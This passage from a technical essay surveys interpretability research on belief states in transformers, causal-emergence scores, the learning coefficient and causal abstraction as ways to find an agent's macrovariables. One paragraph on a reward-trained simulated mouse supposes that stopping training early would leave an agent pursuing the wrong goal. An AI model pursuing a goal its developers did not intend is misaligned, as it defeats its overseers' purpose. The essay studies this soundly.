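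In this example every distinct belief is also a distinct causal state, because the predicted chance of a signal, 0.3 + 0.5 × p(A), changes with the belief. But if a modeller splits A into two identical copies, beliefs that differ only in how they divide A's probability between the copies lead to the same predictions, so they belong to one causal state. Grouping beliefs by causal state removes the kind of redundancy that left the number of states in the T-maze undetermined.

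Predicting a process can also require far more states than generating it. The machine has two hidden states but infinitely many causal states, because an observer who sees an unbroken run of signals passes through the beliefs 0.682, 0.781, 0.824 and so on, approaching 0.85 without reaching it.

### Why training to predict should favour belief states

Engineers train language models to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word. A network that treated the histories 01 and 10 as the same would predict the next digit just as well, but the digit after that less accurately. Training on next-token prediction alone therefore penalises a network for discarding differences between histories that affect only later tokens.

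The argument is strongest for recurrent networks, whose internal state is their only record of the past. A transformer has access to earlier tokens, so it could in principle recover a distinction when needed. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, therefore only hypothesize that the information will be present somewhere across a transformer's layers at each position in the text.

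Infinitely many hidden-state machines can generate the same data, so training on the data cannot determine which one did. Shai and colleagues argue that the data still determine a single set of probability distributions over futures, and that these distributions have a natural arrangement in space, in which histories with similar futures lie close together. A network should learn this arrangement whichever machine produced the data, although the coordinates it uses to represent it are arbitrary.

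The theory does not require a network to store beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. A hand-built transformer solves one of the prediction tasks below perfectly without storing beliefs that way. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces linearly readable beliefs.

### The smallest model an agent could learn

An agent's observations also depend on what it does. The corresponding rule groups two histories together if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible sequence of future actions. The resulting model is called the ε-transducer. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) proves that it is the smallest model of an environment that uses only information from the past, and that it is unique apart from the names of its states. An agent that starts with any other accurate predictive model can reach the ε-transducer by merging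 the states that behave identically.

Rosas and colleagues want to know how to build efficient simulated worlds for testing AI agents. Their paper's title refers to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which can't tell a good simulation from reality. Many simulations would look the same to the agent, so a tester can choose among them. They find that no single choice is best for every purpose.

Merging states that behave identically, a version of lumpability that includes actions, may not produce the smallest possible model. A tester can always reach it by allowing negative "probabilities". The predictions for observable events remain correct, but nobody can sample a sequence of hidden states from such a model or say what a weight of −0.2 on a state means. The ε-transducer can be much larger, but each of its states can be read as a set of predictions. A search for the smallest accurate model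 of an agent's world could therefore return one that nobody can interpret.

The uniqueness proof depends on a choice of actions and observations, and it applies to an ideal predictor. It does not establish whether a trained network comes close to that ideal.

### Fractals in small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested this on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its residual stream, the running list of activations to which each layer adds its output. They used linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from the 64 activations at each position. When projected onto a plane, the activations reproduced the fractal.

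A regression with 64 inputs can find patterns that aren't there, so the controls matter. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared in a held-out 80% of the data when the regression was fitted to the other 20%. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences collapsed the projection to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, different beliefs always give different next-token predictions, so the network might have been storing only those predictions. A second process tests this possibility. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, which leads to 36 belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. No single layer contained this geometry,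 which appeared only in the combined activations from all the layers.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer arrives at the Mess3 fractal. In such a network, attention gathers information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result at each position separately. The paper reports that the fractal present after attention was different and did not match the beliefs.

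Their explanation is that exact updating has to go through the tokens in order, whereas attention adds up contributions from all of them at once. It therefore starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token, as though the others had not occurred. For the machine with states A and B, the two methods compare as follows:

| Signals in a row | Exact probability of A | Sum of separate corrections |
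|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| 3 | 0.824 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 1.037 |

The sum counts overlapping evidence more than once and eventually exceeds 1. In the trained network, the MLP bends the intermediate fractal into approximately the right shape.

The theory also predicted that one attention unit would not be enough for some versions of Mess3, a prediction that could easily have failed. In these versions, the hidden state tends to change at every step, so a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative as it recedes into the past, but attention weights can't be negative. One-unit networks did perform worse on these versions, and adding a second unit fixed the problem. The formula's fit gradually worsens when each state emits its own characteristic token less than about 20% or more than about 60% of the time, and Piotrowski and colleagues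 studied only Mess3. A probe in the wrong place would also have missed the belief and found a different orderly variable.

### Beliefs about separate parts

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked whether networks save space by keeping a separate belief about each part of the world. They ran five processes side by side, each with three hidden states, and combined the outputs into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the tokens indicated that they had parts. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or 10 in total.

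Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained transformer's activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. The separate beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular directions. Wider networks with room for the full joint belief gave similar results, and recurrent networks also tended to represent the beliefs separately, though less clearly.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, and a fake one is misleading about all five parts at once, so the correct beliefs about the parts become correlated. Keeping a separate belief about each part therefore loses information. The networks' representations still fell to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and those of the networks trained with the most noise expanded later. The transformers moved towards treating the parts as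 independent without being designed to, whereas engineers build a similar simplification into a variational autoencoder when its encoder outputs no correlations between latent variables.

In these processes, each part's belief corresponds exactly to a prediction of that part's next output. The experiment therefore shows how the network arranges its predictive information, but unlike the 2024 experiment, it can't separate beliefs from next-token predictions. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) develops the related theory of splitting an ε-transducer into smaller ones, each with its own interpretable belief.

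### Large language models given an unfamiliar process

The networks in these experiments were tiny and had been trained on the same processes they were tested on. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six openly available language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters, on prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden-state processes. The researchers designed 30 of these processes for the study, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

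Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the researchers overwrote the belief at the last ten positions with a different one, the model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief. Random beliefs did not have this effect.

The probe scores are less impressive than they look, because in three of the four families of process, probes did surprisingly well even on activations from sequences with no long-range structure. Real sequences usually gave higher scores, and the size of the difference varied as the theory predicts, so some of the signal is genuine. The models' predictions were also well short of ideal. The main model was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last four tokens or so, even though its activations contained enough information to do better.

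### Interacting agents

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) moves from parts that run side by side to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a small stochastic machine with a memory, and its actions are the other's observations. A transformer learns to predict the next actions from the past actions of both agents.

Suppose each agent has three memory states and the second has two possible actions. A predictor has to track the first agent's memory together with the second agent's memory and latest action, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. Their probabilities add to 1, so a joint belief has 17 dimensions. If the predictor keeps a separate belief about each agent, it needs two dimensions for the first and five for the second, or seven in total. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that this loses nothing if the two beliefs start independent, because each observed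 exchange updates them separately.

In the main experiment, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. However, with the order of the agents swapped, probes scored at least 0.83 even on the untrained network. The sequences were only eight tokens long, so an untrained network's random mixture of the tokens probably contains much of the information a probe needs. The improvement during training is therefore better evidence than the final score, and the interventions are better evidence than either.

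The researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence, leaving its belief about the other agent unchanged. This edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original next prediction and the exact Bayesian prediction for the mixed pair of beliefs. Blends of the old and new beliefs produced predictions in between.

Whether editing the network's belief worked depended on how the activations were changed. A probe finds activations from which one can calculate the belief, but changing those sometimes had little effect. The edits worked when the researchers instead fitted the regression from beliefs to activations and changed the activations accordingly. Total cholesterol raised the same problem, since a single score doesn't specify which of its components to change.

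The edits were unreliable in two loops that contained a process called the simple nonunifilar source, and the researchers don't know why. In one arrangement, the edits closed 74% of the gap between the prediction and the target for one agent and 90% for the other. In the reverse arrangement, they closed 69% for one agent but left the other's prediction 41% further from the target than it was without an edit.

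They also found that discarding information can make prediction harder. In another pair of agents, hiding one agent's actions increased the exact belief from 8 dimensions to about 22. If the hidden action "left" would have put the other agent in state 1 and "right" would have put it in state 2, the observer has to remember which possibilities go together, and two separate beliefs can't record that. The trained networks also needed more dimensions, on average 16 with both agents visible and 27 with one hidden, so a coarser view of the world doesn't guarantee a simpler macrovariable.

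Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process of two variables, however it arose, can be described as two agents interacting, so successfully splitting a belief state into separate beliefs is not evidence that there are two agents. The split is informative only if it reduces the number of dimensions. Even then, a process may allow several splits, and there is no theory yet of which one a network will learn.

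### Agents that choose actions

All of these networks were trained to predict tokens, and none was an active-inference agent. The experiments compared the networks' activations with the exact beliefs for a process the researchers knew, but an active-inference agent's generative model may be wrong.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a further complication. One can group an agent's histories by what the environment would do under any future actions, by what the agent would do under any future observations, or by what the two will actually do together, and these groupings generally differ.

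In their example, an agent can toss a hidden coin or leave it alone, and after either action it gets an unreliable report of which side is up. If reports are right 80% of the time, each report of heads multiplies the odds of heads by four. An agent that could leave the coin alone forever would need infinitely many beliefs. But if the agent follows a routine of tossing the coin, leaving it alone once or twice, and tossing it again, only seven beliefs about the coin ever occur, and the agent needs just three memory states to carry out the routine.

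A network trained on recordings of this agent might therefore have a compact internal state that describes the routine but not the coin. It would predict well until the agent did something new. Anyone who wants to explain behaviour may prefer the agent's own three states, which are closed and uniquely determined by its responses. But these states summarise what the agent does without showing how it does it. An agent can also have a great many of them. If every change to a long prompt alters a language model's answer, almost every history is its own causal state. *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* (2026) notes the obvious remedy of tolerating some error and merging histories whose futures are only similar.

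Tests on agents are still scarce. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends the case for linear probes to transformers trained on games of chance with hidden information, though these models also learn by predicting the next token. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) builds an explicit estimate, with a measure of its uncertainty, into a reinforcement-learning agent, so there is less to discover. Baltieri and colleagues call it an open challenge to find out what reinforcement-learning agents model.

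A reward-trained agent also has less need than a predictor to keep a full belief. A predictor of camera images has to track a flickering lamp, while a robot looking for a cup can ignore it. Probes for the full belief might therefore fail on a competent robot simply because it ignores details like the lamp.

### Comparing a belief with a temperature

Belief states do well on most of the tests that temperature passes. They discard detail while still predicting something useful. In the Mess3 network, two numbers summarised the relevant part of 64 activations. Unlike the belief supplied by the synchronisation map, belief states can retain information from the whole history, such as a cup the robot saw before turning away.

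Bayes' rule makes the exact belief closed, but closure is less certain in a transformer, which computes a new belief from the tokens at every position instead of updating the last one. Ehrlich and colleagues made their edits after the final layer, whose output no later position uses, so an edit could affect only one prediction. Nobody has yet shown that an edited belief persists the way a heated gas stays hot until the heat escapes. Balcells and colleagues edited earlier layers, but they also leave open whether the extra information in a belief affects predictions beyond the next token. A researcher could test this properly in a recurrent agent by editing its belief about the cupboard once and seeing whether the agent goes back for the cup several steps later.

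The number of dimensions is a more obvious difference. A gas has one temperature however many molecules it contains. Belief states are similar in part, since the number of dimensions a network used hardly changed when Ehrlich and colleagues increased its width from 60 to 240. But the number grows with the complexity of the world, because a belief over 10,000 hidden states can need 9,999 numbers. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language or board games the full belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A network could then store only a compressed version, and current theory doesn't determine what that version would keep.

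Causal states and temperature describe different aspects of a physical system. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies causal states to rows of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the simplest such row, only neighbours interact, so someone reading from left to right needs to remember only the last spin. The row therefore has two causal states at any finite temperature. The causal state describes where the reader is in the pattern, while temperature determines what kind of pattern it is by setting how likely the next spin is to match the last, for example 88% in a cold row and 73% in one twice as hot.

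A belief state is thus a macrovariable in the sense of a closed, predictive summary, but it isn't a small set of quantities with the same meaning in every system. Beliefs about separate parts come closer to being such a set. A two-dimensional belief about one agent is small enough to plot, and researchers have changed it without disturbing the belief about the other. However, it is closed only if the network receives everything that passes between the agents as input, and an AI agent that watches people through a single camera rarely will.

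## Single-number measures of an agent's macroscopic organisation

In an ordinary environment, nobody knows an agent's exact beliefs, so a probe can't be checked against them. Some researchers instead calculate a score from the agent's activations or weights, intended to measure how far the agent is organised as a whole. The score might show where in a network to look for a macrovariable, or it might be a macrovariable itself, as temperature is.

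### Information that only the whole carries

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) calls a feature of a system causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. Suppose a computer repeatedly replaces two bits with random ones but preserves their parity, so that 01 can become 01 or 10 but not 00. Neither bit alone helps predict the next pair, but the parity predicts the next parity perfectly. The paper calls this causal decoupling. If the parity instead sets the next value of the first bit and the second bit is random, the paper calls it downward causation, because the whole determines the future of a part. When the data are purely observational, "causal" means only "predictive".

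This differs from dynamical independence, which asks whether the whole microstate adds anything to a variable's own past. Causal emergence asks whether the variable does better than the parts taken one at a time. The usual test is

Ψ(V) = I(V_t ; V_{t+1}) − Σ_j I(X_{j,t} ; V_{t+1})

where V is the proposed feature, X_j is the j-th part, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Ψ is positive, V is emergent. If it is negative, the test is inconclusive.

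The million coins, starting in a random arrangement and with one turned over at random at each step, show what Ψ rewards. The scores in bits are:

| Quantity | Information about its own next value | Sum of what single coins provide | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 10.0 | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State of coin 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full list of coins | 999,980.1 | 999,978.6 | 1.4 |
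| Which neighbouring pairs match | 499,981 | 0 | 499,981 |

The number of heads scores higher than parity, coin 17 and the full list, but the last row scores far higher still. It records whether coins 1 and 2 match, whether coins 3 and 4 match, and so on. This list of matches scores so high because a single coin gives no information about whether its pair matches, and only one entry in the list changes at each step. The list of matches is nearly useless for forecasting the share of heads, so a search for the highest Ψ would return a very poor macrovariable.

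The score also depends on how a researcher divides the system into parts. In the two-bit example, a researcher could record the parity and the first bit instead of the two original bits. This keeps the same information but makes parity one of the parts, so its Ψ falls from 1 to 0. Rosas and colleagues accept that emergence is always relative to a chosen set of parts. Molecules are an obvious choice for a gas, but there may be no obvious choice for a network whose latent coordinates training has fixed only up to a rotation.

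Calculating Ψ also requires a candidate feature V. However, Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has some emergent feature exactly when its parts carry synergy, which is information about the future available only from several parts together. A researcher can therefore establish that an emergent feature exists without knowing what it is.

### Sixteen terms and one score

Φ_r can be calculated without first choosing a candidate macrovariable. It comes from integrated information decomposition, which *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) describes for a system of two parts. Information about the system's future can be redundant (available from either part), unique to one part, unique to the other, or synergistic. The future system can hold that information in any of the same four forms, so the decomposition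 has 16 terms.

Information theory supplies only 15 equations for the 16 terms, so the researcher has to add a rule for measuring redundancy. A common rule takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two parts provide. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) note that some properties people want from such a rule are incompatible, and that no rule is best for every purpose.

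An older score takes the information the whole system carries about its future and subtracts the information each part carries about its own future. Mediano and colleagues give three two-bit systems that all score 1. One preserves parity, one uses parity to set a single bit, and one, which involves no synergy, copies the first bit into the second.

The older score can also be negative, because it subtracts redundant information twice. In *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) add the redundancy back once to obtain Φ_r. In their whole-brain simulation, they gradually strengthened the connections between regions until average activity rose sharply. At that point the older score dipped, often below zero, while Φ_r peaked.

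Ψ has a similar fault, since it counts information shared by many parts once for each part. Sas, Rosas and colleagues corrected for this in a simulation of ten flocking birds in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026). For a flock circling in a rigid formation, a first correction changed Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66. The ranking of systems can also depend on which version of the score is used. A looser flock scored highest of the three they compared before correction, but the rigid flock did after the full correction.

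Φ_r is the sum of nine of the 16 terms. One measures the information the whole carries about the future whole, three measure what the whole carries about the future parts, three measure what the parts carry about the future whole, and two measure information transferred from one part to the other. Because of the two transfer terms, the system that copies a bit has a Φ_r of 1, so a high Φ_r does not by itself show causal emergence.

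### Φ_r in an agent trained on prediction error

*Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (Pae, 2026) measures Φ_r in a small agent that moves around a grid without reward. The agent's observations are very noisy, moderately noisy or almost clean, depending on which of the grid's three zones it is in. A fast latent state of 16 numbers encodes the neighbouring squares and the agent's last action. A slow latent state of 12 numbers, which Pae calls the "perspective" latent, accumulates history through a recurrent network. The slow latent is trained to predict the next observation and to change smoothly, and the part of the objective that trains the agent's actions is blocked from influencing it.

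Pae trained 30 copies from different random seeds and recorded ten episodes from each. The average scores were:

| Latent state | Φ_r |
|---|---|
| Fast latent, trained | 0.011 |
| Slow latent, trained | 1.42 |
| Slow latent, trained, with time steps shuffled | 0.009 |
| Slow latent, untrained | 2.98 |

The slow latent scored much higher than the other latent in every trained copy, and the shuffled result shows that the score depends on the order of events. But only the slow latent has a memory, so anyone who had seen a diagram of the agent would have expected this result, as Pae partly acknowledges. The untrained agents are more informative, because a recurrent network with random weights had about twice the Φ_r of a trained one. A high score therefore reflects the architecture more than anything the agent has learned.

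Training did change the terms that make up the score. The whole-to-whole term rose from an average of −0.51 to +0.12, while the whole-to-part terms fell from 3.41 to 1.22. This method estimates information separately at each moment and allows negative values. Pae's significance tests treat episodes from the same network as independent, which overstates their certainty. Comparing networks rather than episodes is safer, and the whole-to-whole term was positive on average in 22 of the 30 trained networks but only nine of the 30 untrained ones.

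Pae also reversed the noise levels partway through some episodes, so the noisiest zone became the cleanest. In trained agents the whole-to-whole term barely changed (+0.04), while the whole-to-part terms fell by 0.23. In untrained agents the whole-to-whole term rose by 0.51 and the whole-to-part terms fell by 1.36. Training may therefore have made one aspect of the slow latent's organisation more stable, although Pae notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of this design from the effect of training any recurrent network.

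The agent is only partly an active-inference agent. It learns to perceive by reducing prediction error, but a separate learned objective trains its actions, and it never scores plans by expected free energy. The results therefore apply to its perception and memory, not to how it chooses actions.

The larger problem is that the method chooses a coarse-graining before it calculates Φ_r. It estimates how strongly each pair of latent coordinates is linked, splits the coordinates into two weakly linked groups, and averages each group. Φ_r describes these two averages, but the calculation doesn't test whether they are closed or whether the agent uses them.

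Averaging can also cancel the signal of interest. The strength of each link is −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is a correlation, so correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 count as equally strong. Two coordinates that move in opposite directions can therefore be placed in the same group, and averaging them removes most of what they share. Reversing the sign of a coordinate or rotating the latent space can change this average without changing the agent's behaviour, so Φ_r can differ between two agents that carry out the same computation.

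### Reward and generalisation

Pae's finding that training lowers Φ_r seems to conflict with *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026), which linked causal emergence to success in reinforcement learning. Pigozzi and Levin trained agents in six environments, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In each environment, they ran every combination of two algorithms and two architectures ten times, and they recorded 50,400 test episodes in all. They measured a 64-number latent state by the same method of splitting and averaging, but describe their score as the sum of only the whole-to-whole and whole-to-part terms.

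They described how the score varied over time using features such as its trend and number of peaks, and compressed these into two numbers. They then measured how closely the overall change in this description aligned with the direction associated with higher reward, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (the opposite direction). The results were 1.00 for landing a spacecraft, 0.99 for the pendulum, 0.86, 0.49 and 0.35 for three walking tasks, and −0.95 for Crafter. Changes from one step to the next had almost no alignment with reward in any environment.

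This measures the direction in which a description of Φ_r changes. That direction could point towards higher reward even while Φ_r itself fell, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But the alignments of standard measures of the latent state, such as its entropy and autocorrelation, did not differ significantly from those of causal emergence, which weakens the case for giving causal emergence a special role.

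Pigozzi and Levin's evidence on prediction is stronger. They used measurements from the first 20% of training to predict an agent's final reward, and causal emergence predicted it better than the best single standard measure in all six environments. The standard measures combined did better than causal emergence in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to them improved the predictions in three environments and did not worsen them in the others. Causal emergence is therefore a useful early indicator, but Pigozzi and Levin say their results cannot show whether it contributes to learning.

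In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) studied generalisation in a network that predicts time series and takes no actions. The network has 500 recurrent units with fixed weights, followed by a narrow trainable layer. They generated data from three-variable systems, such as the Lorenz attractor, and disguised each system by projecting it into ten dimensions at a random angle. After training on three systems, the network could predict three others only if it had the narrow layer.

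The study used Ψ instead of Φ_r, with the 500 units as the parts. V consisted of the three main directions of variation in the narrow layer, which closely matched the original three variables. Ψ fell and then rose during training, while the prediction error fell throughout. Networks made smaller errors when V predicted its own future well. Among networks whose V did this equally well, those whose individual units carried less information about V's future made smaller errors.

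Rajpal and Goodman fitted a small network to brain recordings from eight rats learning a maze and found a similar fall and rise. They leave open whether a network needs an emergent representation to generalise. Ψ repeatedly subtracts information shared among the 500 units, so some of its rise could reflect a change in how much information they share.

| | Pae | Pigozzi and Levin | Rajpal and Goodman |
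|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Mainly prediction error, no reward | Reward | Prediction error |
| Score | Φ_r, nine terms | Φ_r, described as whole-to-whole plus whole-to-part | Ψ |
| What the score describes | Two group averages | Two group averages | Three chosen directions against 500 units |
| Main result | 2.98 untrained, 1.42 trained | Alignment with reward from 1.00 to −0.95 | A fall followed by a rise as error declines |

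These numbers are not on a common scale, so comparing them does not show which network is most integrated. In Rajpal and Goodman's study, the three directions are a better candidate for a macrovariable than Ψ, because they summarise the system's state at each moment, while Ψ is a way of evaluating them.

The best evidence that such scores can locate something important comes from language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez et al., 2026) measured synergy between components of several models and found most of it in the middle layers. Riedl and Rosas report that networks with random weights lacked this pattern. Pae's untrained agents, by contrast, had high Φ_r. Removing the most synergistic attention heads (the units that gather information from earlier text) also damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing the most redundant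 ones. The score therefore helped find components that matter, although it did not identify the variables those components compute.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, provides a different score, the learning coefficient λ. It describes the weights of a trained network and does not depend on the activations at any particular moment. Its definition uses the region of weight settings near a solution that have a loss within a small amount ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

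For example, suppose a network has one weight w and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. Adding a second weight that has no effect on the loss leaves λ unchanged. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, and researchers treat a low value as a measure of simplicity.

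*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates in weight space leave the local value of λ unchanged. Measuring the weights in different units therefore gives the same λ, which is an advantage over Φ_r.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After n examples, the free energy of the region around a solution with average loss L is approximately

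F ≈ nL + λ ln n

and the learner favours the region where F is lowest. The second term appears because n examples cannot reliably distinguish settings whose losses differ by much less than 1/n. The volume of settings that remain is therefore proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this is λ ln n. This F is a free energy for a belief about the weights, not for an agent's belief about its surroundings.

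Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.101 and a λ of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 12:

| Examples | F for A | F for B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,010 + 92.1 = 1,102.1 | 1,000 + 110.5 = 1,110.5 | A |
| 100,000 | 10,100 + 115.1 = 10,215.1 | 10,000 + 138.2 = 10,138.2 | B |

B always fits better, but the learner assigns a higher probability to the simpler A until it has enough data. The switch comes when n/ln n, where n is the number of examples, equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 2/0.001 = 2,000, so the switch comes at about 19,800 examples. At 10,000 examples the odds are roughly 4,500 to 1 in favour of A, ignoring smaller terms such as the effect of the prior.

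The thermodynamic comparison is closer for λ than for most quantities in this field, with λ corresponding to a heat capacity rather than a temperature. Researchers estimate λ by letting the weights fluctuate randomly around a solution at a chosen "temperature" and measuring how far the average loss rises. The rise in nL is approximately λ times the temperature. Similarly, the energy of an ideal gas rises in proportion to its temperature, at a rate given by its heat capacity.

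Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents that learn from reward. They replaced loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected return and the best possible. In their test, a simulated mouse looks for cheese that is often, but not always, in the top-left corner of a grid. They estimated λ in 25 networks as training passed through three stages:

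| Stage | What the mouse does | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 |
| 3 | Goes directly to the cheese | 328.7 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and λ rose, as the theory predicts if the learner accepts a more complex solution once it has enough data to justify it. This also suggests why training might produce an agent with the wrong goal. If training had ended at the second stage, the mouse would have pursued the corner instead of the cheese, because going to the corner is simpler and usually works.

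The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between the two an open problem. Their estimates of λ also gradually fell during the third stage while the policy hardly changed, so two agents can behave in almost the same way and have different values of λ.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses λ to determine which of several solutions with equal loss a Bayesian learner would favour, as part of a method for steering training towards a chosen solution. Exact values of λ remain hard to derive. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a new upper bound for small networks because an earlier bound was sometimes far above the known value.

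Even an exact λ could not serve as a macrovariable of an agent's state. A robot with fixed weights has the same λ whether it remembers a cup or an empty shelf in the cupboard, so λ cannot explain when the robot goes back there. λ may still help a researcher decide where to look for the variable that does. Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating λ for one layer at a time, which could reveal new internal structure before it affects the agent's visible behaviour. If λ changes in one layer, a researcher could compare that layer's activations before and after the change.

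## What an explanation of behaviour loses without identified macrovariables

A researcher might estimate the learning coefficient layer by layer and find where a robot's network changed during training, but be unable to identify a variable there. She can still explain some of what the robot does, because there is more than one way to explain an action.

### Three explanations of one turn

A warehouse robot trained on an active-inference objective has to fetch a box from either the left or the right aisle. A minute ago it looked down the left aisle and saw no box. At the junction it turns right. An engineer could explain the turn by the robot's objective (it minimised expected free energy), by a variable (it believed the left aisle was empty) or by its mechanism (these weights and activations produced this motor command).

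All three explanations may be true. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt a standard that helps to compare them. On their view, to explain an event is to identify what made a difference to it and to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Here are four such questions about the robot:

| What if... | Objective alone | Variable | Mechanism |
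|---|---|---|---|
| it had believed the box was on the left? | No answer | It would have turned left | No answer until someone knows which activations to change |
| its camera had recorded this other image? | No answer | An answer if the image clearly shows a box or an empty shelf | An exact answer, from running the network |
| activation 212 had been zero? | No answer | No answer | An exact answer |
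| a robot with different weights had seen the same empty aisle? | No answer | It would also turn right, if it formed the same belief and wanted the box | No answer without that robot's weights |

For a single robot, the mechanism looks like the best explanation and is in a sense complete, but it explains behaviour only one case at a time. To predict from the mechanism what the robot will do in next month's warehouse, an engineer would need next month's camera images. If she knows the macrovariable, she can say in advance that the robot will skip any aisle it believes to be empty.

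### Why the objective excludes too little

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.05 to the box being on the left and 0.95 to it being on the right, and its preferred probabilities are 0.9 for seeing a box and 0.1 for seeing none. It will see the box if it enters the correct aisle, so there is no ambiguity, and expected free energy equals the risk. The risk is 1.99 for the left aisle and 0.02 for the right, so the robot turns right.

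A second robot thinks the box is almost certainly on the left and prefers not to see boxes. Its scores are the same as the first robot's, so it also turns right. If we reverse only the belief or only the preference, the robot turns left. The statement "it minimised expected free energy" is therefore compatible with either turn, and with two opposite beliefs for each turn. It rules something out only once we specify the generative model.

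Defenders of the free energy principle largely accept this. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) says that an active-inference agent's behaviour depends only on its generative model, and that choosing the right model is an open problem.

Philosophers disagree about how much the free energy principle explains by itself. Piekarski, in *Incorporating (variational) free energy models into mechanisms*, quotes Paweł Gładziejewski's view that the principle is a powerful heuristic but perhaps lacks "any non-trivial commitments" about how organisms are causally organised. Jakob Hohwy sees it as a regulatory principle that guides the construction of more specific theories. Piekarski argues for the stronger claim that variational free energy is a real constraint on any mechanism that works by using a generative model. Even if he is right,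 an engineer would still need to know which generative model the robot has to predict its turn.

The defenders' best reply is that principles of least action in physics are just as general. A physicist who knows only that a ball's path makes the action stationary can't calculate how high the ball will go. She also needs the Lagrangian, which here is kinetic energy minus potential energy. With it, she can calculate that if the ball returns to the thrower's hand after two seconds, it has risen 4.9 metres.

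This is a fair reply to the objection that generality is itself a fault. But the Lagrangian, like the free energy of an ideal gas, has one formula for every case, and a physicist can measure every quantity in it. By contrast, the robot's engineer wrote only the general form of its generative model, and training put the content into the weights.

### Matching interventions at two levels

"It believed the left aisle was empty" is a better explanation only if the robot's network really works that way, at least approximately. Causal abstraction provides a standard for judging this, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition roughly as

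τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the detailed system, H is the simpler model, and τ is the coarse-graining. L_i is L after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on H. Intervening on L and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and then intervening on H. Closure is the same condition with the passage of time in place of the intervention.

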